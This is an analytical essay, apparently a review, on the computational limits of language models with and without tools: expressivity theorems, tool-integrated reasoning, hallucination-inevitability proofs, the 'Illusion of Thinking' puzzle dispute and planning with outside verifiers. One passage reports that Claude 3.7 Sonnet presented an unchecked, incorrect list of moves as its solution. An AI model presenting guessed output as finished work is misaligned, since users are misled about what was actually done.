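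With external memory, the system can go beyond P if its time and storage are unlimited. Schuurmans made a language model simulate a universal Turing machine under this condition. The later paper by Schuurmans and colleagues, in which the model keeps adding to a string, shows why storage is decisive. If the model adds exactly one symbol each time its window moves forward by one, the unread part of the string never grows, and the system can compute only what a machine with a tape as long as its input can. If it can sometimes add two, the unread part can grow, and the system can carry out any computation, even with a window of two symbols.

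### What a code interpreter adds

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argued from two theorems and a set of experiments that a code interpreter adds to a language model's abilities. This isn't obvious if chain of thought can already solve every problem in P.

Wu and colleagues claimed that reinforcement learning on text alone makes some of a model's possible outputs more likely and others less likely, but can't produce a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. They called this an "invisible leash". Lin and Xu started from this claim, but because a language model in practice gives almost every text some tiny probability, they counted only outputs with a probability of at least some threshold ε. They called the set of these outputs the model's *empirical support*.

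Their first theorem is that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a model with a tool strictly contains that of the same model without it. One half of the proof is that a model can always ignore its tool, so it can still write anything it could write without it.

The other half uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box from cryptography that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and repeats that string if the input recurs. The problem is to give the oracle's output for a certain input. A model with access calls the oracle and copies the reply, while a model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the complete solution has probability p with the tool, it has probability p · 2⁻ᵐ without it. For m = 20, that is about a million times less likely, and one can choose a threshold between the two values.

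This proof is sound but narrower than it looks, because the oracle supplies information that no amount of reasoning can produce. A human mathematician without access to the oracle would also have to guess, as with the earlier question about today's weather in Vienna. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a widely used scrambling function, as a practical counterpart to the oracle, but SHA-256 is a fixed public procedure that a model could in principle work through step by step.

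Their second theorem is about computation under a fixed token budget, which covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from tools. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but carrying it out in words takes at least one step per number, far beyond any current budget. For any budget, there is a problem large enough that the written-out calculation doesn't fit but the program does. Some strategies are therefore possible only with the interpreter.

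The theorem compares *strategies*, but a model may find a shorter one that gives the same answer. For example, it can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of a loop. To show that text alone cannot solve a problem within the budget, one would have to rule out every such shortcut, which again requires a lower bound on the task. And a short program helps only if the data don't have to pass through the context. One line of code can solve a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the million coefficients would have to be in a file.

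In an informal appendix, Lin and Xu extended both arguments to search engines, proof checkers and external memory. An algorithm that needs more writable storage than the context can hold becomes feasible when a tool provides the storage, much as in Schuurmans's construction.

For the experiments they used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter available. They then tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems in a set called Omni-MATH. The measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a large k, it estimates whether a model can solve a problem at all, however rarely. Each attempt could have up to 16,384 tokens. The results, in per cent, were:

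| Test | Tool, 1 attempt | Text only, 1 attempt | Tool, 256 attempts | Text only, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

On the AIME, the gap after 256 attempts is two problems in one year and three in the other. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. The Omni-MATH result is stronger evidence. There, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with the tool, and 1.8% only without it. So a model that can ignore its tool doesn't always behave as it would have without one.

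The comparison does not isolate the tool's effect, because the model with the tool had gone through the extra training, while the text-only curves appear to come from Qwen3-8B without it. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by testing four versions of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without reinforcement learning and with and without code. Code raised pass@k compared with text alone, but as k grew, the versions without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained ones or overtook them. This suggests that the tool accounts for the wider range of solvable problems, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes success on the first attempt more likely. Deng and colleagues also inspected a sample of answers by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct ones.

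Lin and Xu tested whether the interpreter served only as a fast calculator. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model scored about nine percentage points higher with the interpreter than without it after 256 attempts.

One of their transcripts suggests how. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers m and n, each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits into a circle of a certain size. The model itself had to turn the geometry into an equation. It then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs for a solution, and the interpreter ran the program.

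Neither theorem guarantees that a model will manage this part. In the random-oracle proof, Lin and Xu assume that the model makes the right call with a non-negligible probability. If it does so once in a thousand attempts and m = 20, the same solution has a probability of about one in a billion without the tool. The theorem then holds by a wide margin, even though the agent with the tool still fails 999 times out of 1,000.

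The experiments show the same dependence on the model's choices. On one hard AIME problem, the trained model made no code calls in four of 16 attempts. Lin and Xu then adjusted the training to reward earlier use of code. The average number of calls per AIME 2025 problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Limits that bind every computer

An agent that consists of a model, a harness and a code interpreter is a computer program. Any limit that applies to all programs therefore applies to the agent as well as the model, regardless of which part does the reasoning.

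The best-known result of this kind is that the *halting problem* is undecidable. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester would be wrong about it. A better model or a faster interpreter would not change this result. But an agent can still settle many particular cases, for instance by running the program and seeing it stop.

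Other problems are solvable in principle, but their hardest instances take too long to solve. The travelling-salesperson problem is *NP-hard*, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. The Held–Karp algorithm solves the problem quickly for 20 cities, but for 60 it needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps a second. Sikka and Sikka's other examples include the exhaustive checking of large hardware and software designs, where the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. This growth seriously limits agents that verify software, as it does every conventional verification program.

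Worst-case results also don't rule out success on the cases that people care about. Peng and colleagues pointed out that programs can solve very large instances of some NP-complete problems, because decades of work have produced methods suited to the kinds of instances that occur in practice. An agent can call those programs, while a text-only model would have to imitate them token by token.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

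*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims a universal limit of this kind for false answers. It defines a formal world in which a function f gives the one correct output for every possible input, and a language model is any computable function that always produces an output. The model *hallucinates* with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on at least one input.

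Their proof uses *diagonalization*, the method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One lists all the models in some class, in all their stages of training, and numbers all possible inputs. Then one defines f so that it disagrees with model 0 on input 0, with model 1 on input 1, and so on. With yes-or-no answers and only three models, it might look like this:

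| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer f | no | no | yes |

The construction makes each model wrong on at least one input, and a small change to it makes every model wrong on infinitely many. A single model is a list of one, so such an f exists for every computable model.

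The proof doesn't depend on architecture or training, so it still applies when a model is given tools. An agent with an interpreter and a limit on its steps is also a computable function that always produces an output, as is a pocket calculator or a railway timetable program. For each of these, one can define a "truth" f that it gets wrong. But the theorem gives no reason to think that any of them errs on the questions it was designed to answer, because f is constructed to disagree with the particular models being considered. If f is fixed in advance as, say, multiplication, some program always computes it correctly.

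A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them extremely rarely. If it failed only on prompts longer than a billion characters, it would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no user would ever notice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the proof doesn't show that it is pervasive. A reply to the inevitability proofs, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. It notes that computers are useful even though uncountably many functions are non-computable.

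*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models a system with retrieval as an *oracle machine*, a computer with access to a source of answers that it could not compute itself, and concludes that such a system escapes the limit completely. This holds if the source really has the answers. However, a stored database with a search program is also computable, so the diagonal construction also applies to the model and database together. Retrieval avoids the limit only when the source supplies something from outside the program, such as a measurement or a person's reply. People often use retrieval to get such information, but the system is then only as reliable as its source.

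The more practical dispute is whether models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala derived a statistical lower bound on how often a model with good predictive performance produces falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. Two years later, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI denied that hallucinations were "inevitable" for systems as a whole. According to Landymore, they expected accuracy never to reach 100% but argued that language models "can abstain when uncertain".

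This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, because the two groups define hallucination differently. For Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f has another answer. An early version of Wang and colleagues' paper likewise counts refusal as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* uses the example of a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A person asked for a sentence that they themselves cannot generate would fail too. In everyday use, a hallucination is a false statement presented as true. A program that answers arithmetic questions by calculation and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates in this sense, although it has limited use as an assistant.

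In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination problem to scoring. Most of the influential evaluations they reviewed award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model that is 10% sure of an answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so abstaining would be better. Of the tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for indicating uncertainty, and it gave very little.

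An agent can also abstain partially. If it can't run Held–Karp on 60 cities, it can return the best route it has found and say that it hasn't proved the route is the shortest. That answer is true and a dispatcher could use the route, though it doesn't solve the problem the user set.

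## Long step-by-step execution: the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The theorems about transformers don't establish how many steps a real model can carry out in text before it makes a mistake. In June 2025, Apple researchers tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) by giving language models four kinds of puzzle without any tools. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. The researchers suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied that the answers were too long to write out, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a sensible solver would have written a program.

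### The experiment

The size of each puzzle depends on a number N:

- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, N disks of different sizes lie on the first of three pegs. The player moves them to the third peg one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In *Checker Jumping*, N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty square between them. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
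- In *River Crossing*, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In *Blocks World*, the player rearranges N blocks into a given stack and may move only the top block of any stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning (or "thinking") models with similar ordinary models. They paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. For the version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves one by one, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

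On small puzzles, the models without thinking matched or outperformed the thinking models and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The thinking models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they started to write less, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same sizes.

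### How long the answers are

Moving N disks requires moving the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk, and then the smaller disks on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ᴺ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimated in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that a model needs about 8 tokens to write one move, and the table uses this estimate. The table's last two columns give the chance of a flawless solution if the model gets each move right with a fixed probability.

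| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | practically 0 | 3.8% |

With 13 disks, the list of moves alone exceeds 64,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues therefore called a collapse at about that size mathematically inevitable. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison also wrote that he thought the models were running out of output tokens. A higher limit doesn't help much, since even the 128,000 tokens of the largest current models are enough for at most 13 disks.

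But the models failed well before 13 disks. A model could write out the eight-disk solution ten times while thinking and still have more than 40,000 tokens left. The first illegal move in the eight-disk answers typically came after only 40 or 50 moves. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, so that every remaining solution fit within the limit, and still found the collapse.

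The length of the answer does help explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles. Lawrence Chan of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, repeated part of the experiment and reported the results in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then list incorrect moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try.

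Chan saw this as evidence of good judgment. That seems fair for the refusals, since few people would write out a thousand moves by hand, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still presented a wrong list as its solution.

### River Crossing

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for four or more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, as Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored the models zero on them.

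In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They explained that its structure changes at six pairs, where a four-person boat becomes the best choice. This indirectly acknowledges that the original paper's cases with six or more pairs had no solution. The correction doesn't remove the main result, because most models already failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around the fourth move.

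Lawsen wrote his paper largely with Claude Opus and told Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, that he had intended "obvious satire". The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that he later called it a joke filled with errors. The first version greatly overestimated the tokens needed for the Tower of Hanoi, because it assumed that a model would write out the complete list of moves again at every step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defended the Apple paper, dismissed the reply as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen was still right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve.

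He had less support for his claim that the models lost marks for correctly recognizing unsolvable puzzles. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, which does have a solution. Without tools, the model failed to solve puzzles of this kind and in some cases confidently declared them "logically impossible". So a model can call a puzzle impossible without having worked out why.

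In one transcript that Shojaee and colleagues published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a very short puzzle in which it had to take two actors and their agents across a river. It rejected several legal moves because it lost track of who was on which bank. It then accepted a solution that puts the first actor on the far bank with the second actor's agent and without their own agent. The prompt had even included a correct five-move solution to this puzzle as an example of the answer format. Neither the token limit nor the impossible cases can explain this failure.

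Shojaee and colleagues suspected that River Crossing was hard for the models because the web contains few worked examples of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, although it takes 31 moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the *shortest* sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Lawsen noted that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, while fast methods can find one that is nearly as short. A model that followed the instruction may have used much of its reasoning to minimize the number of moves, which did not affect its score.

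### How errors accumulate

The last two columns of the table follow an argument that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has made in talks since 2023. If each token has a probability e of making a correct answer unreachable, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

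This could account for a sudden collapse without any special barrier at a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, an extra disk roughly squares the chance of a flawless solution, because it doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. At a constant error rate, that corresponds to a mistake in about 0.67% of moves. The same rate predicts success on 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. On a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, this looks like a cliff, although the model is no worse at any single move. (The 18.2% probably means four correct answers out of 22 after filtering, so these figures are rough.)

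For the same reason, measuring progress in disks makes it look small. A model with a tenth of the error rate can carry out about ten times as many moves, but this adds only about three disks. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer where a 2026 model would fail from the sizes at which they failed.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results. It would put the first mistake at about the same point with ten disks as with twelve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Chan observed that on larger puzzles the model stopped working out the moves and simply wrote a list, which could explain why its error rate rose.

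Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random variation in the output caused the collapse. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most probable token, and it failed at eight disks instead of nine. The failure therefore does not require randomness. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and these mistakes accumulate too. The setting also makes repeated answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so 25 answers provide little more evidence than one.

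LeCun's formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. This is true of the final list of moves, because the simulator failed any answer containing an illegal move, but in the chain of thought a model can notice a mistake and go back.

Suppose a model gets 1% of its moves wrong at first, but checks each move and corrects 99 out of 100 mistakes. Only one move in 10,000 is then still wrong, and the chance of a flawless 13-disk solution rises from practically zero to 44%, even though the solution is as long as before. A second, equally good check that errs independently of the first would raise the chance to 99%.

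So the formula doesn't show that long answers must fail, but a model needs to check its work well to avoid failing. The models Shojaee and colleagues tested checked their work poorly. With eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its chain of thought were correct. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then considered wrong ones.

### Following a supplied algorithm

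Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that supplying the algorithm didn't help, since finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. For the Tower of Hanoi, the result is easier to understand if the models already knew the algorithm. Chan saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce it without help, so the prompt probably added nothing new. The models still couldn't carry out a few hundred steps without a mistake, and Khan and colleagues also attribute the result to this.

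Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. However, the "algorithm" they supplied for it was a search procedure, in which the model tries every possible move and backtracks whenever it gets stuck. A model following this procedure still has to find the solution and keep track of dead ends. The Checker Jumping result therefore gives little support to the claim that models cannot follow a known series of steps.

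### Letting a program do the steps

Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to measure how the models reason, and because standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Excluding tools is a reasonable way to study a language-only model.

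They went further, however, and asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a series of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate tools. This assumes that using a tool requires the same ability as doing the tool's work. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, tested the assumption on the same four puzzles. They used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 together with the corresponding thinking models, and compared four conditions:

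1. The model answered without tools.
2. The model wrote a program and then worked through it itself, in text.
3. The model used a *scratchpad*: it could write its answer in up to five parts and pass notes from each part to the next.
4. The model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it.

They ran each combination five times at each of six sizes, from N = 3 to N = 13. The table shows total successes out of 30.

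| Puzzle | Model | No tools | Model runs its own program | Scratchpad | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 15 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Qwen 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Qwen 3 Thinking | 6 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
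| Blocks World | Qwen 3 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Blocks World | Qwen 3 Thinking | 10 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| River Crossing | DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| River Crossing | The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, no model solved a puzzle with nine or more disks when it had to carry out the steps itself, but every model solved every puzzle when Python carried them out. The models could therefore write a correct program without being able to follow one for the 511 moves that nine disks require. A scratchpad that let them answer in five parts didn't help, which suggests that they didn't fail at nine disks for lack of space.

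Lawsen found something similar when he asked several models for a function that prints the 15-disk solution. He reported very high accuracy with answers of under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. These results show that an agent with an interpreter can produce a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but they show little about unfamiliar problems, since the program is a common beginner's exercise and a model may have memorized it.

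Blocks World is a better test of whether a model can write a program for itself. There, the interpreter raised both thinking models to a perfect score but didn't help DeepSeek-V3. The interpreter was the same for all four models, so the difference must come from the programs they wrote.

The River Crossing figure for DeepSeek-R1 can't be right as reported. Song and colleagues wrote that they used the boat sizes of the original experiment, but with those sizes the puzzles for 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs have no solution. Those puzzles account for 16 of the 24 reported successes. Either the boat was larger than they stated, or their checker accepted illegal crossings.

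No model solved Checker Jumping in any condition, and Song and colleagues concluded that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. But with three checkers on each side, the seven squares allow only 140 arrangements, which a program can search almost instantly. The models must have written faulty programs, or given their answers in a form that the grader didn't accept. If their programs were faulty, the models have a real weakness in stating the problem as a program, which is unrelated to the length of the solution.

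Khan and colleagues studied how models use an interpreter after a wrong first attempt. They gave River Crossing to o4-mini and to GPT-4o, which is not a thinking model. With Python, both solved puzzles of up to five pairs, usually by *breadth-first search*, in which a program checks every position reachable in one crossing, then every position reachable in two, and so on. In a later test with 20 pairs and a boat for four, both models treated a complete search as impractical.

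GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty rule, ran it and returned an invalid solution. Although o4-mini also started with a faulty idea, it found the error by simulating the crossings in Python. It then switched to a method that keeps pairs together, tested it and returned a correct solution. In this case the interpreter helped mainly by letting the model check its own plan and recover from a mistake, a kind of recovery that LeCun's formula leaves out.

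The evidence is thin, however. It consists of three saved ChatGPT conversations, one of them without tools, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The 20-pair puzzle with a boat for four is also easier than it looks, and the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three is harder. With 20 pairs, two pairs can cross and one can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. This takes 37 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent.

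Chan asked why anyone should judge the model alone when ordinary chatbots already come with a code interpreter. According to Chan, Marcus held that a generally intelligent system should be able to do tasks like 13-digit arithmetic and the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi reliably by itself. The two disagree mainly about what should count as general intelligence. Both can be right, since a model that can't do these tasks reliably by itself may still be able to do them with a code interpreter.

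### A million moves without an interpreter

An agent can also carry out a long series of steps reliably without handing them to a program. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the current position and the strategy, and the model had to give only the next move. The harness sampled each move several times and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a fixed number of votes. It discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a wrong format.

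The voting makes a large difference. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If an answer wins with a lead of k votes, the probability that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a million, so the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34%. With a lead of four, the chance of an error on each move falls to about one in 96 million, and the chance of completing them all without an error rises to 99%. Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would, on average, make its first mistake around the hundredth move.

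This calculation assumes that errors in the votes are independent. If the model consistently misread a certain position, the wrong move would win the vote there however many times the harness asked. The method also requires a task that divides into small steps, each with an answer that the harness can compare with others. It is wasteful for the Tower of Hanoi, since a short Python program can print the same million moves in seconds.

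## Planning and outside verifiers

When an agent solves the Tower of Hanoi with a program, the method is already known and the program only carries it out. *Planning* is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the action is taken and the goal is met at the end.

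*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) gives the example of a ferry that has to swap two cars between two docks. The ferry and car 1 start at dock 1, and car 2 starts at dock 2. A valid plan has six actions: board car 1, sail to dock 2, unload car 1, board car 2, sail back, unload car 2. If the fourth action is missing, the sixth is impossible, because car 2 isn't on the ferry.

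A model can also produce a valid plan without working out the steps itself, by recalling a plan from its training data or reformatting one from the prompt. To separate planning from recall, researchers rename the actions and objects. *Mystery Blocksworld*, for example, is the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld with misleading names. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on remembered Blocksworld plans will do much worse.

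### The claim that language models cannot plan

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They doubted that image input would change this. They also thought that enthusiasts for agents confused acting with planning, since being able to call a tool doesn't guarantee that a series of calls will achieve anything.

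One of their reasons was the theoretical argument that a model can't be reasoning in a principled way, because it takes the same time to produce the next token however hard the problem is. Like Sikka and Sikka's theorem, this argument applies only to a single token.

Their main evidence came from tests that are now out of date. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems with automatic checking, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. Claude 3 Opus did best of six models on 600 Blocksworld problems, solving 59% without an example in the prompt, but it solved none when the names were misleading.

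The models were no better at checking. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was bad at this and equally bad at recognizing correct colourings. Letting it criticize its own answers and try again made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

Hirsch and colleagues found a likely cause. They gave models a starting state and a series of actions and asked for the resulting state. GPT-4 got 69% right. It got 71% right when asked which of four actions was possible in a given state, compared with 25% for guessing. Some models described a ball as both in the robot's grip and on the floor of a room. A model that loses track of the state in this way can't reliably tell whether a plan works.

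### Propose, check and try again

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model suggests plans and other programs decide whether to accept them:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Converters, which may use the model, put the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. The critics examine the plan. *Hard* critics check correctness, for instance whether preconditions hold or the plan stays within a budget. *Soft* critics assess style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
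4. If a critic objects, a controller collects the objections and adds them to the next prompt. An objection may be a bare "no", a list of errors or a suggested repair.
5. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept one or the attempts run out.

A critic is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it checks. If the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs obeys the rules they check, however unreliable the model is.

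The loop finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one, which the design doesn't guarantee. The critics can also check the wrong thing, because they rely on a description of the actions and the goal, which Kambhampati and colleagues suggest an expert should write with the model's help. If the description leaves out a bridge closure, for example, the critics can approve a route across that bridge.

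Early results showed that an outside verifier can help, but that the gain depends on the plans the model proposes. When VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description, critiqued the model's plans, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in a logistics domain. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

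GPT-4 solved a third of the problems on its first attempt. If each of 15 attempts had independently had that chance of success, it would have solved 99.8% of the problems rather than 82%. The attempts were evidently not independent, and the model kept failing on the same problems even with feedback.

Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the design on TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of trip requests with budgets and other constraints. The best earlier methods scored 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding critics that check the constraints raised performance to about six times the baseline, which would still be only about 4%.

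### Translating the problem for a planner

In a second design, the model translates the request into a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a classical planner searches for the plan. PDDL describes the possible actions in one file and the objects, starting state and goal in another. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that some of the twenty models it tested could supply actions missing from such descriptions.

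Kambhampati and colleagues regarded translation as too small a role for a language model. Translation works only if the problem fits the formal language and the planner can search it in reasonable time. A loop with critics avoids the first restriction because each critic can use its own representation, but it requires the model to come up with the plan rather than just describe the problem.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this second kind that also repairs its translations. A model turns the request into a structured summary and then into PDDL. A planner tries to solve the result, and a validator reports errors. The model then chooses a specialised prompt, such as one for syntax errors or missing constraints, and revises the files up to four times. Finally, it translates the plan into ordinary language.

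They compared the system with the same models answering directly. The first four rows below are from PlanBench and the last three from Google's Natural Plan benchmark (success in per cent):

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
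| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner made a very large difference to GPT-5.4 on PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash had almost nothing to gain. (Several of the Gemini percentages can't come from three runs of 50 problems, as the paper describes, so the number of problems was probably different.)

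Trip planning shows how translation can fail. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did the same. The planner then solves the wrong problem, as it did with the misread delivery request. La Malfa and colleagues blame the benchmark's ambiguous labels, which is partly fair, but Gemini's 98% shows that a model can work out the intended convention.

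Translating a problem for a planner sometimes lowers the success rate. On *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of the hard cases alone but only 20% with the planner. The model could evidently solve most of these puzzles, so the losses came from a faulty description or from the planner's difficulty processing it. The weaker GPT-5-mini did better with the planner, solving 34% of the same cases, compared with about 13% without it in an earlier study. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, GPT-4o solved no problems with or without the planner.

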